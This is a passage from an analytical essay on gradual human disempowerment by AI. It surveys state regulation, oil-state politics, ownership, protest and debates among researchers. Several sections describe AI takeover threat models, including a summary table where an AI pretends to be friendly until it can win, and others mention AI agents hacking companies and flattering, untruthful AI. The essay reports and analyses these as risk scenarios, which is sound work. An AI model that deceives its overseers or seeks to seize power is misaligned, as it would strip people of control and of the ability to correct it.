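| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days |
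| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028 |

These duties give officials more information, but none of them lets a state block a release. The attack on Hugging Face developed within days, so even under New York's deadline, officials might receive a report only after the damage was done. Enforcement may also be weak. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

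Lawsuits could cost companies much more. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the Hugging Face attack foreseeable. California acted four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. Lawsuits this slow may still work against a company that causes repeated, recoverable harm, because the threat of damages can change its behaviour, but they would not stop a takeover already under way.

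China's government has far more power to command than California's, but its draft export controls of October 2026 are fairly restrained. They cover 23 AI technologies, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). They would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad but not access through websites or apps, which the Commerce Department treated as an export in June. They also exempt technology that is already public. The draft shows that Beijing is willing to control who gets Chinese AI, but gives little evidence of whether it would restrain its own developers for safety.

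The measures above only partly weaken the claim that AI operates in a regulatory vacuum. Kulveit and colleagues were mainly comparing AI with human labour, which is subject to minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax. None of these measures imposes comparable costs on replacing a worker with AI. Governments in 2026 intervened over security, secrecy and accidents, but left the incentive to replace people largely unchanged.

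### What a later government inherits

Building a more capable state seems the obvious remedy for weak regulation, but it could make the opposite danger worse. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a government that automates its administration in good faith and then loses power to an autocrat. The danger develops in four steps:

1. Officials use AI to handle more cases. Its answers are uncertain, so they add fixed criteria and records that determine whether a decision passes review or gets flagged.
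2. As the number of cases grows, human reviewers cannot examine every doubtful one, so the criteria become more standardised.
3. An autocrat takes office and inherits the system. The records make open lawbreaking easier to detect.
4. But standard criteria are also easier to learn. The autocrat's officials can submit one version of an abusive decision after another until one passes.

In a traditional bureaucracy, someone who wanted to use a regulator against political opponents would have to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or leak the plan. An automated system lets a few people do this quietly, with plausible paperwork for every case.

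Peterson writes the chance that democracy fails under the autocrat as F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ). F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, and it falls as standardisation rises. μ measures how vulnerable the system is to abuse that follows the rules. It equals μ₀ + ηxs, where μ₀ is the vulnerability without automation, x is the scale of the automated system, s is its degree of standardisation, and η shrinks as safeguards get stronger.

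Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that F₀ is 40 percent with no standardisation, 10 percent with half and zero with full standardisation. Let μ₀ be zero, and let ηx be 0.3 for a small system and 0.6 for a large one. The chance of failure is then:

| Standardisation | Small system | Large system |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 23% | 33% |
| Full | 26% | 45% |

Some standardisation helps in both cases, but full standardisation leaves the large system more vulnerable than none. Peterson also finds that a temporary push for efficiency can have lasting effects, because later democratic governments may undo only part of the system.

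In the model, better records for courts and auditors always reduce the danger if they don't also make the criteria easier to exploit, so it does not imply that governments should avoid rules or records. Governments can limit how many versions of a decision political appointees may submit, keep the people who test decisions apart from those who carry them out, and speed up appeals. The model is theoretical, and its reversal depends on the assumption that each further round of standardisation does less than the last to prevent open abuse. Peterson offers institutional reasons for that assumption but does not estimate the size of the effect in any government.

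The American framework for AI models has a different weakness, because its secret criteria and broad discretion leave a later autocrat with few rules to get around. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Clear, published rules would make that harder, but rules set by executive order are easy to rescind. Within hours of returning to office, President Trump rescinded the Biden-era order that made leading AI companies share safety test results (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). Anthropic wants Congress to create a transparent process for blocking unsafe models. Such a law would be harder for the next president to abolish, so it would need safeguards against political abuse from the start.

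## The premise that institutions serve people only because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take away a government's reason to serve its citizens, even if the government is capable and its laws are good. Economies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to treat people reasonably well. In their view, that pressure disappears once machines do the work, bring in the revenue and fight the wars. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed".

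In the weak version of the argument, institutions serve people partly because they need them and partly because of other influences, such as elections, law and sympathy. In the strong version, those other influences depend on institutions needing people, so elections and law lose their force soon after that need ends. Kulveit and colleagues treat voting as a separate influence, but their conclusion that humans probably end up powerless requires something close to the strong version.

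They support the economic half of the argument with two figures. Workers receive about 60 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the United States, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. The figures add up to more than 100 percent because one divides GDP by who earns the money and the other by who spends it. The first is meant to show that the economy runs on human work and pays people for it, and the second that businesses make money mainly by selling households what they want.

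Both figures describe today's economy and are little help in predicting what would follow automation. If the owners of AI companies spent as much as workers do now, consumer spending could stay at 70 percent, but businesses would serve far fewer people.

### Taxes, soldiers and schools

For the political half, Kulveit and colleagues draw on historical research about why states began to serve their subjects. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers built their states largely by preparing for war. Armies cost money, and people who had money could hide it, move it or fight the tax collector. Rulers who wanted steady revenue had to bargain with these people, and many parliaments and legal rights grew out of those bargains.

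The political scientist Margaret Levi explained why such bargains last. A government can punish people who don't pay their taxes, but it can't chase everyone, so it relies on most people paying because they believe the government keeps its promises and their neighbours pay too. The same applies to military service. Australian voters rejected conscription in two referendums during the First World War, so the government had to keep relying on volunteers to fight overseas.

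But rulers who need people can also coerce them, so people benefit from being needed only if they can refuse to provide what others need. Tilly described Russia as a state built mainly on coercion. Its tsars needed peasants to farm and fight, so they tied them to the land and conscripted some for life. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. After the Black Death made labour scarce across much of Europe, wages rose in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later imposed serfdom.

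Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* is a modern test of the tax bargain in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a campaign collected property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods out of 356. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 percent. Political participation rose by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent, as more residents attended town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government.

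Random selection matters here because taxes and political rights often grow together for other reasons. *Building State and Citizen*, an earlier draft of the study, notes that elites may widen the vote to justify taxes for projects they want. The research centre ICTD cautions that many residents had never faced the tax before, so the effect may fade. The experiment also measured what citizens demanded, not what the government gave them. And it tested what happens when taxation begins, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns governments that stop needing it, where people who are used to having a say might keep demanding one.

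Schooling fits the argument less well. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who assembled data on 109 countries over 200 years. She found that states typically took control of primary schooling long before they became democracies, so pressure from voters can't explain most of its growth. In her account, states mainly wanted obedience, and demand for skilled workers was a much weaker motive. Governments often expanded schooling after internal conflicts, as Chile's did after the civil war of 1859, especially in provinces that had rebelled. Her research therefore supports the claim that states educate people out of self-interest, but not the claim that they do so because the economy needs them.

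Fear of revolt is also central to a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, summarised in Morrison's *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009). In this theory, citizens under a dictatorship occasionally manage to organise. If the elite can't credibly promise them enough to prevent a revolution, it gives them the vote, which lets them protect their gains once they are no longer organised.

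Each explanation implies that AI would have to replace something different:

| Why rulers gave people rights or services | What AI would have to replace |
|---|---|
| They needed taxes | Revenue from people's work |
| They needed armies | Soldiers and the workers who supply them |
| They feared revolt | Police and troops who might refuse orders |
| Elites wanted public projects | The elites' own need for taxpayers to fund them |

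These changes need not happen at the same time. A government could get most of its revenue from AI companies long before it could do without human police. In the meantime, citizens would lose one source of influence but keep another, which might give them time to protect their position in law.

### What oil did to politics

Some governments already operate largely without taxing their citizens and get much of their money from outside sources, usually oil sales. Political scientists call these rentier states. According to the rentier-state thesis, such governments don't have to bargain with taxpayers and can buy support with jobs and subsidies. Kulveit and colleagues see a parallel with states that would get their revenue from AI profits.

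The evidence is disputed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged such findings in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that something else about oil countries, such as their history, explained both oil dependence and dictatorship. So they used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of any fixed trait of a country.

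They found no sign of a "resource curse". Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose. Nineteen seemed to become more democratic, and the other 26 had no clear pattern.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found two problems. The first was the lack of a comparison group. Oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries did so much faster, so looking at oil countries alone could hide a negative effect of oil on democracy.

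The other problem was that the data mixed two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person a year became democracies at more than twice the rate of those that produced more, and with the dividing line at $500, they did so at five times the rate.

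The estimated effect on the level of democracy is smaller and depends on the year it is assumed to begin. If it began in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by about one point out of 100 over five years, compared with 4.7 points if it began in 1984.

This history matters for AI because oil became a political problem only when governments captured the profits. A government that owned the leading AI systems would resemble an oil state after nationalisation. A government that taxed private AI companies would still have to bargain, but with those companies instead of its voters.

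Later research supports the part of the thesis about revenue. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, built a better dataset and found that oil wealth makes countries less democratic in the long run, mainly by changing where governments get their money. Morrison, using data for 1973 to 2001, had instead found that revenue from sources other than tax, including foreign aid, made both dictatorships and democracies more stable. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, say that scholars still disagree about whether the curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence that great oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

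Established democracies seem much safer. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares 12 oil countries with weighted mixtures of countries that had similar politics but no oil shock. Oil reduced democracy in most cases, but not where democracy was already strong. Masi and two co-authors (2024) similarly found that resource income weakened governments' ability to raise taxes, except where institutions limited the executive's power. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that politics in Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, hasn't changed as the resource curse would predict. That is weak evidence so far, because Prichard and colleagues found that the effects develop slowly.

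The oil states also give some reason to doubt that people lose their livelihoods when they lose political leverage. Morrison found that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spent more on social programmes. Qatar gives its citizens, who are about a tenth of its population, free education and generous public services, even though its economy depends more on migrants, who do most of the work and have far fewer rights. In Equatorial Guinea, however, much of the population stayed poor while oil made the ruling family rich.

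The comparison with oil states may still understate what AI could do. Qatar's rulers need Qataris to staff the government, and no oil state can do without human soldiers. A state that automated government work and soldiering would have fewer reasons to buy its citizens' support.

### Care for people who do not work

Rich countries already spend heavily on people whom neither employers nor armies need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities. This is evidence against the premise, though perhaps weaker than it looks, because those people may be relying on the bargaining power of others. Pensioners vote, today's workers expect to retire, and anyone can become disabled. When Otto von Bismarck's government introduced old-age pensions in Germany in 1889, one purpose was to draw younger workers away from socialism.

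The treatment of those who have little to offer in return is a harder test. Rich countries gave about 0.3 percent of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. An American programme against HIV, launched in 2003, has saved an estimated 25 million lives, mostly among people who will never vote in an American election. But in 2025 the US government dismantled the agency that delivered much of its aid. Farm animals have even less bargaining power. Many countries ban cruelty to them, yet farmers still keep billions in cramped sheds because this makes meat cheaper. People do care about the powerless, but they often stop acting on that concern when it becomes expensive.

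In a much richer world, even a little concern for people might be enough to support them. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, 0.3 percent of it would equal 30 percent of today's output, or roughly $4,000 a year for every person now alive. People could live on that if food and housing cost no more than they do in poorer countries today. Duvenaud expects something like this at first, perhaps for a long time, with cheap services and luxury apartments. In his account, the danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it.

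### Who would own the machines

People could also keep their influence as owners. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that if nobody earns wages, all income goes to the humans who own the machines, land and companies. Competition doesn't force them to give up ownership, since they can let AI systems make as much money as possible and keep the profits themselves.

Davidson also considers AI systems that earn wages. Because these systems are easy to copy, he expects their wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of the computers the systems run on, which would leave the systems nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax that income at over 50 percent and give the revenue to people.

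Davidson doesn't conclude that everyone would be fine. Suppose that 60 percent of income goes to labour and 40 percent to capital, and that AI then takes over all work and makes the economy ten times larger. Income from capital would rise 25-fold. A household that used to get $60,000 in wages and $2,000 from its savings would now get $50,000 from its savings alone. A household that used to get $2 million from investments would get $50 million, and one without savings would get nothing. The poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 percent of household wealth, and many of them would therefore get close to nothing. Davidson accepts that economic power would become highly concentrated, but he sees no reason for humans as a whole to lose it.

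Jan Kulveit replied that ownership would be less secure than it looks. During a radical change in technology, people may own shares in the wrong companies. Property rights and taxes work only if the state enforces them, so people would depend more on the state. Davidson asked why that dependence would increase. A co-author of the paper answered that workers who lose their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

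To reduce this dependence, Davidson suggests that a government could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns, so that nobody would need a new handout each year. Alaska has done something similar on a small scale since 1982 by paying residents a yearly dividend from oil money, though the state owns the fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans still receive a dividend, but they also still have votes and jobs, so the state still needs them.

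Duvenaud compares future owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had land and political connections but, he says, mostly missed out on the new wealth. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because some landowners made fortunes from the coal under their fields or the houses built on them, and many families stayed rich long after they had lost their political power. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't keep a small share of the income forever. He claims that they would be very vulnerable, because they would own an economy that they neither ran nor understood.

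### Whether the scenario needs misaligned AI

Davidson thinks that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either involve misaligned AI or end in power concentration. Kulveit disagrees, though partly because the two define alignment differently. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that gradual disempowerment would require misalignment if "aligned" meant doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection.

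Under the more modest meaning, much depends on whom the AI serves. A company's AI could serve the company perfectly while everyone outside it loses influence. In Kulveit's view, if a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials end up approving decisions they no longer really make. If it serves the president personally, he thinks a republic turns into a dictatorship.

The dictatorship would be a case of power concentration, which Davidson already considers a serious risk. Their disagreement is about AI that serves the institution. Davidson asks why officials wouldn't see the problem coming and change the AI's goals. He also asks why an AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purposes, such as protecting its people.

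Davidson expects people with money to get the culture they want. Kulveit answers, in part, that culture largely determines what people want in the first place. Social media users with almost no money can already influence the views of some of the richest people in the world. If AI produced most of what people read and watch, owners and officials might come to want things that weaken their own position.

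Davidson tried to write the best version of this story himself. In it, people come to believe that AI deserves to inherit the future, stop caring about what happens in 20 years, and prefer AI that flatters them to AI that tells the truth. He found the version with aligned AI more convincing than he had expected, but still didn't consider it a large threat. He argued that companies would need truthful AI for work that people can check, and that their employees would want truthful advice for themselves.

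Another co-author expects safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition keeps people from using the safe kind, even if researchers know how to build it. This largely concedes Davidson's point, because the AI in use would then be misaligned. Davidson also doubts that AI would stay only slightly misaligned for long, since developers would have millions of AI systems working on the problem. Reasonably honest systems would help solve it, and systems that secretly sabotaged the work would belong in a takeover scenario. He allows that slight misalignment might last if alignment proved extremely hard.

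Most people can lose their influence even if AI isn't misaligned, as long as it obeys companies and governments that no longer need them. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought warned in an interview with Qureshi that gradual changes, as well as coups, could leave a small elite in control. The elite would lose power too only if its AI were misaligned, its members stopped wanting control, or competition forced them to give it up.

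The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects complete disempowerment by default, even if AI serves its users and developers, because people will keep handing it more power. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

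### Losing relative power

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize questions whether a loss of relative power would be bad. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he objected that the word "disempowerment" can describe a world where humans receive less than 1 percent of income but live very well. When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, he replied with a comparison to the aristocracy, whose influence declined as other people grew richer. Individual aristocrats didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett added that AI systems might have interests that deserve moral weight, so their gains could count as well.

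Humans' share of wealth can shrink even as they grow much richer, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI systems can own property and humans start with 99 percent of all wealth. Human wealth grows by 5 percent a year and AI wealth by 10 percent. After about 99 years each side owns half, but humans are 125 times richer than when they started. They are better off in every way that money can buy, unless the price of something they can't do without, such as land, has risen more than 125-fold.

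Barnett compares humans in such a world to retirees, who live on savings and property they could not defend by force. The law protects retirees, but the people who make and enforce it have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. AI systems would have neither of these reasons to protect human property. Barnett's optimism therefore depends on either legal protections that survive when the more powerful side no longer benefits from them, or a lasting reason for AI systems to keep trading with people.

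## The premise that people stay passive

Human property would be safer if people never lost the power to defend it. In catastrophe scenarios, people might lose that power for three reasons: they don't notice the danger, they notice but don't act, or they act and fail.

| Scenario | What people do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's seed AI | Don't notice | The AI pretends to be friendly until it can win. |
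| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Don't notice | Agencies blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting the plague. |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms | Don't notice in time | The harms build up slowly, and none of them is a catastrophe in itself. |
| Christiano's "bang" | Notice but don't act | People put off costly remedies until they get a clear warning. |
| Christiano's "whimper" | Act and fail | Reformers push in the wrong direction, and states that slow down fall behind. |
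| The race ending of *AI 2027* | Act and fail | Public anger doesn't change the committee's vote. |
| Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it | All three | Growth hides the loss, people who hold back lose to competitors, and AI helps governments stop revolts. |

Misuse scenarios depend less on this premise, because an attacker may strike before the public has anything to react to. Evidence against the premise in other scenarios has to address the reason people stay passive in each one. A poll showing widespread alarm counts against a story in which nobody notices the danger, but not against *AI 2027*, where people do notice.

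### Jedlička's critique

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, challenged the premise directly in August 2026. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, and finds only positive feedback, which strengthens a trend. For example, people who lose their jobs also lose political influence, which makes it harder to protect the jobs that remain. He finds no negative feedback, in which a trend provokes a response that weakens it, such as a strike that wins limits on automation.

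Jedlička blames this partly on the social theory behind the scenarios. Both treat society as a set of interacting systems, an approach that has little room for groups that organise and fight. He proposes several mechanisms that could change the path of AI:

1. **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe is happening. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, workers may turn against AI after layoffs that had other causes.
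2. **Mobilisation and countermobilisation.** People whose income depends on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", and people who have lost work or autonomy could form one of "anti-AI radicals". Many workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation.
3. **Path dependence and lock-in.** Early decisions can be hard to reverse. Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks in 1846, and Jedlička expects choices such as whether to publish models' weights to have similarly long effects.
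4. **Differences between countries.** The European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy and America's lighter regulation should make AI spread at different speeds. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would follow a single worldwide path.
5. **Attachment and reactance.** People can grow fond of machines. In one experiment he cites, children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. But people can also feel reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that they think someone is taking away.

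Some people have already begun to resist AI. Hollywood writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to sabotage AI by corrupting its training data.

Jedlička calls the largest possible reaction a "social singularity", a break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity. A technological singularity is a threshold, such as an intelligence explosion, beyond which AI transforms everything. Because the expectation alone can cause the break, it can happen years before the threshold, or even if the threshold is never reached. The reaction must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest doesn't qualify. A prediction of superintelligence could then turn out to be wrong because it frightened people into preventing it, though Jedlička accepts that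 they might instead ignore the warnings.

His charge that the scenarios contain only positive feedback is too strong. Kulveit and colleagues do consider negative feedback, but argue that it would backfire. They argue, for example, that a government that taxed AI to pay everyone an income would gain economic leverage over its citizens. A fairer complaint is that they give far more space to how resistance could fail than to how it could succeed.

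Several of Jedlička's mechanisms could also help AI spread. Lock-in would make AI harder to remove, and people who love their AI companions might campaign for them. Expectations can also speed up development. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) argues that a decade of talk about doom has made AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more after every warning. He gives no figures to separate this effect from investors' ordinary hope of profit. But a government that expects superintelligence could well decide to build it first, which would turn the social singularity into a race.

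Jedlička concedes that nobody can predict when a revolt would come, and that a failed one might strengthen the existing order for decades. His argument is good evidence that disempowerment would not be smooth, but much weaker evidence that people would win.

### Lasting and fading resistance

A small equation can illustrate what the two sides disagree about. Let D be the share of society's decisions that people have delegated to AI, and suppose that it changes over time as follows:

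dD/dt = aD(1 − D) − rD²

The term aD(1 − D) represents adoption, with strength a. Adoption is slow when there are few users to copy and when little remains to delegate. The term rD² represents resistance, with strength r. Resistance grows faster than D because people object more to each new use of AI when AI already runs much of their lives.

Delegation stops growing when adoption equals resistance, at D = a/(a + r). If a is 0.3 and r is 0.1, delegation settles at 75 percent.

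Now suppose that people become less able to resist as they delegate more, perhaps because they no longer have jobs from which to strike. Replacing r with r(1 − D) gives:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)(a − rD)

With the same numbers, a − rD never falls below 0.2, so delegation keeps rising towards 100 percent. The table compares the two cases in percentage points per year:

| Share delegated | Push from adoption | Lasting resistance | Fading resistance |
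|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 8.1 | 0.8 |

The two kinds of resistance look almost the same at first, and by the time they differ clearly, people have already delegated half their decisions.

Fading resistance can prevent full delegation only if r is greater than a. Delegation again settles at 75 percent when r is 0.4, so people would need four times as much initial strength to get the same result. Partial fading is less serious. If people would keep half their strength to resist even under full delegation, delegation would settle at about 84 percent with the original numbers.

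This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured a or r, and a single share gives choosing a film the same weight as commanding an army. But it shows how Jedlička and Kulveit could agree about today's adoption and resistance yet expect opposite outcomes, because they disagree about whether people will remain able to resist.

### How people behave in disasters

Sociologists have interviewed survivors of real disasters since the 1950s and have mostly found that panic is rare and that people nearby do much of the rescue work before officials arrive. On 11 September 2001, ferries, tugs and private boats carried several hundred thousand people out of Lower Manhattan within hours, largely without a prepared plan. Disaster films, by contrast, often show crowds that panic or wait helplessly for rescue.

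Officials who expect panic or disorder can make a disaster worse. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans ordered 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and deal with looters instead.

This research counts against scenarios in which society collapses after a shock, as in Kasirzadeh's account and Christiano's "bang". It is less reassuring about a slow loss of influence, because people usually check what others are doing before they act on an ambiguous warning. Many office workers in the World Trade Center, for example, collected their belongings or made phone calls before they left.

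People also cooperate more easily when they agree on what has gone wrong. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989, sociologists found towns divided over blame and compensation, and the lawsuits lasted almost 20 years. William Freudenburg called such towns "corrosive communities". Gradual disempowerment would have winners, losers and disputed causes, so people would probably respond to it more as they did to the oil spill than as they do to an earthquake.

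### Machine-breaking and mass protest

The best-known resistance to a technology was that of the Luddites, English textile workers who began breaking machines in 1811, and it ended badly for them. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the government sent about 12,000 troops. The authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813, and the movement collapsed apart from some later outbreaks.

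In the Swing riots, which began in 1830, farmworkers in southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of the threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. The government executed 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia. Yet the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that areas near the riots gave more support to parliamentary reformers in the 1831 election. The reform that followed in 1832 gave the vote to more middle-class men, but not to the farmworkers.

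Threshing machines saved farmers little money, because labour was cheap, and some farmers sympathised with the rioters. Mill owners had much more to gain from their machines. Resistance probably works best against a technology that its owners can do without, so it may work less well against AI. However, the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that threshing machines caused less rioting where workers could find other jobs. If AI leaves people without other jobs, it may provoke a much larger revolt than earlier machines did.

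Modern protest movements have a better record. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived a campaign that involved at least 3.5 percent of the population at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people.

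Chenoweth has since qualified this "3.5 percent rule". Campaigns in Brunei and Bahrain failed despite passing the threshold, and the rule describes attempts to topple governments rather than to change a policy on technology. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. Fewer than 34 percent succeeded in the 2010s, partly because governments had learned to divide and monitor them.

Nonviolent campaigns often win because soldiers, officials and workers stop cooperating with the government. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to replace these people, so a high success rate in the past doesn't refute them. It does suggest that protest could work while governments still depend on human cooperation.

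The economist Mancur Olson explained why many people with a common interest may fail to act on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law restraining AI is worth $1,000 to each of 100 million people, or $100 billion in total, but would cost one company $10 billion. If a $50 donation raises the law's chance of passing by one in ten million, the donor can expect to gain only a hundredth of a cent from it. The company has good reason to spend heavily against the law.

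Olson's theory makes large movements look almost impossible, yet millions of people vote and march because they feel angry, loyal or obliged. The theory is better at predicting where opposition will be strongest. A new data centre puts noise, water use and pressure on electricity supplies in one place, so its neighbours have a strong reason to organise. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a U.S. poll in which 72 percent opposed an AI data centre in their community. These opponents may care little about extinction, but they could still slow AI development by making computing power more expensive.

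### Public reaction in 2026

Polling suggests that many Americans are aware of the danger. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a September poll in which 64 percent of adults, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, agreed that AI is developing too fast. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes an October poll with similar results. A third of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction, and 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI. The second risk is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

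Still, half of the people in that poll said AI was good for them personally, and by late October OpenAI and Google's Gemini app had each passed a billion users. People can be passive as users of AI and active as citizens. Many of the 386 experts in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) expected most people to accept AI's influence passively. They were not a random sample, and they answered before the events of the summer and autumn, but their prediction fits daily use better than it fits public opinion.

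Worry about AI also competes with other worries. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities before the November midterm elections. Voters who did care about AI had no obvious party to support, since 39 percent of adults in the poll Labow reports trusted neither party to handle it well. Americans also disagree with the strictest campaigners, because CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they want to slow AI development but not stop it.

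The reaction to one resignation shows how quickly attention can grow. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The copy of Hubinger's post that Marcus reproduces shows 37.2 million views.

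Foot (2026) reports in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* that tens of thousands of people joined the campaign group Pause AI UK within days. Its first protest, in 2023, had drawn two people. This is a small example of what Jedlička describes, because a warning about future AI moved people to act, though news of AI agents hacking companies had also alarmed them.

Few of the new supporters joined street protests. Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) reports that about two dozen people attended the rally on 17 September. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026) reports that hundreds marched in London in November.

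Small crowds are a poor guide to what people will do later. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people, one of whom would riot alone. Another would join if one person was already rioting, another if two were, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. But if the person who would have joined one rioter waits for two instead, only one person riots. The two crowds hold almost identical opinions, so observers can't tell from a poll or a small protest how close a society is to revolt.

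Institutions have also acted, with mixed results so far:

- **Schools.** New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students in September, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These are the two largest school districts in the country. The bans show that officials can quickly refuse a popular technology, but they don't restrict its development.
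- **Courts.** On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they cite company leaders' own warnings about the danger. If they win, those warnings will have helped to stop what they described.
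- **Congress.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Reason criticised it in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). It hasn't become law.

President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". According to ABC News, he met technology leaders in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Some American states have binding AI laws, but none stops development.

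All this makes it hard to argue that people won't notice. It also weakens the claim that they won't act, although most have done little more than answer polls. The lawsuit and the bill are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether people will act and fail.

### How opposition could be defeated

Defenders of the gradual scenario can accept that people will resist and still expect the resistance to fail. Kulveit and colleagues point to economic pressure, persuasion and surveillance as reasons.

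Economic pressure affects individuals as well as companies and states. Someone who refuses to use AI may lose customers, and may lose touch with friends if much of social life runs through AI. Common rules would help, but the companies that profit from AI can use their money to block them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing governments and public attitudes.

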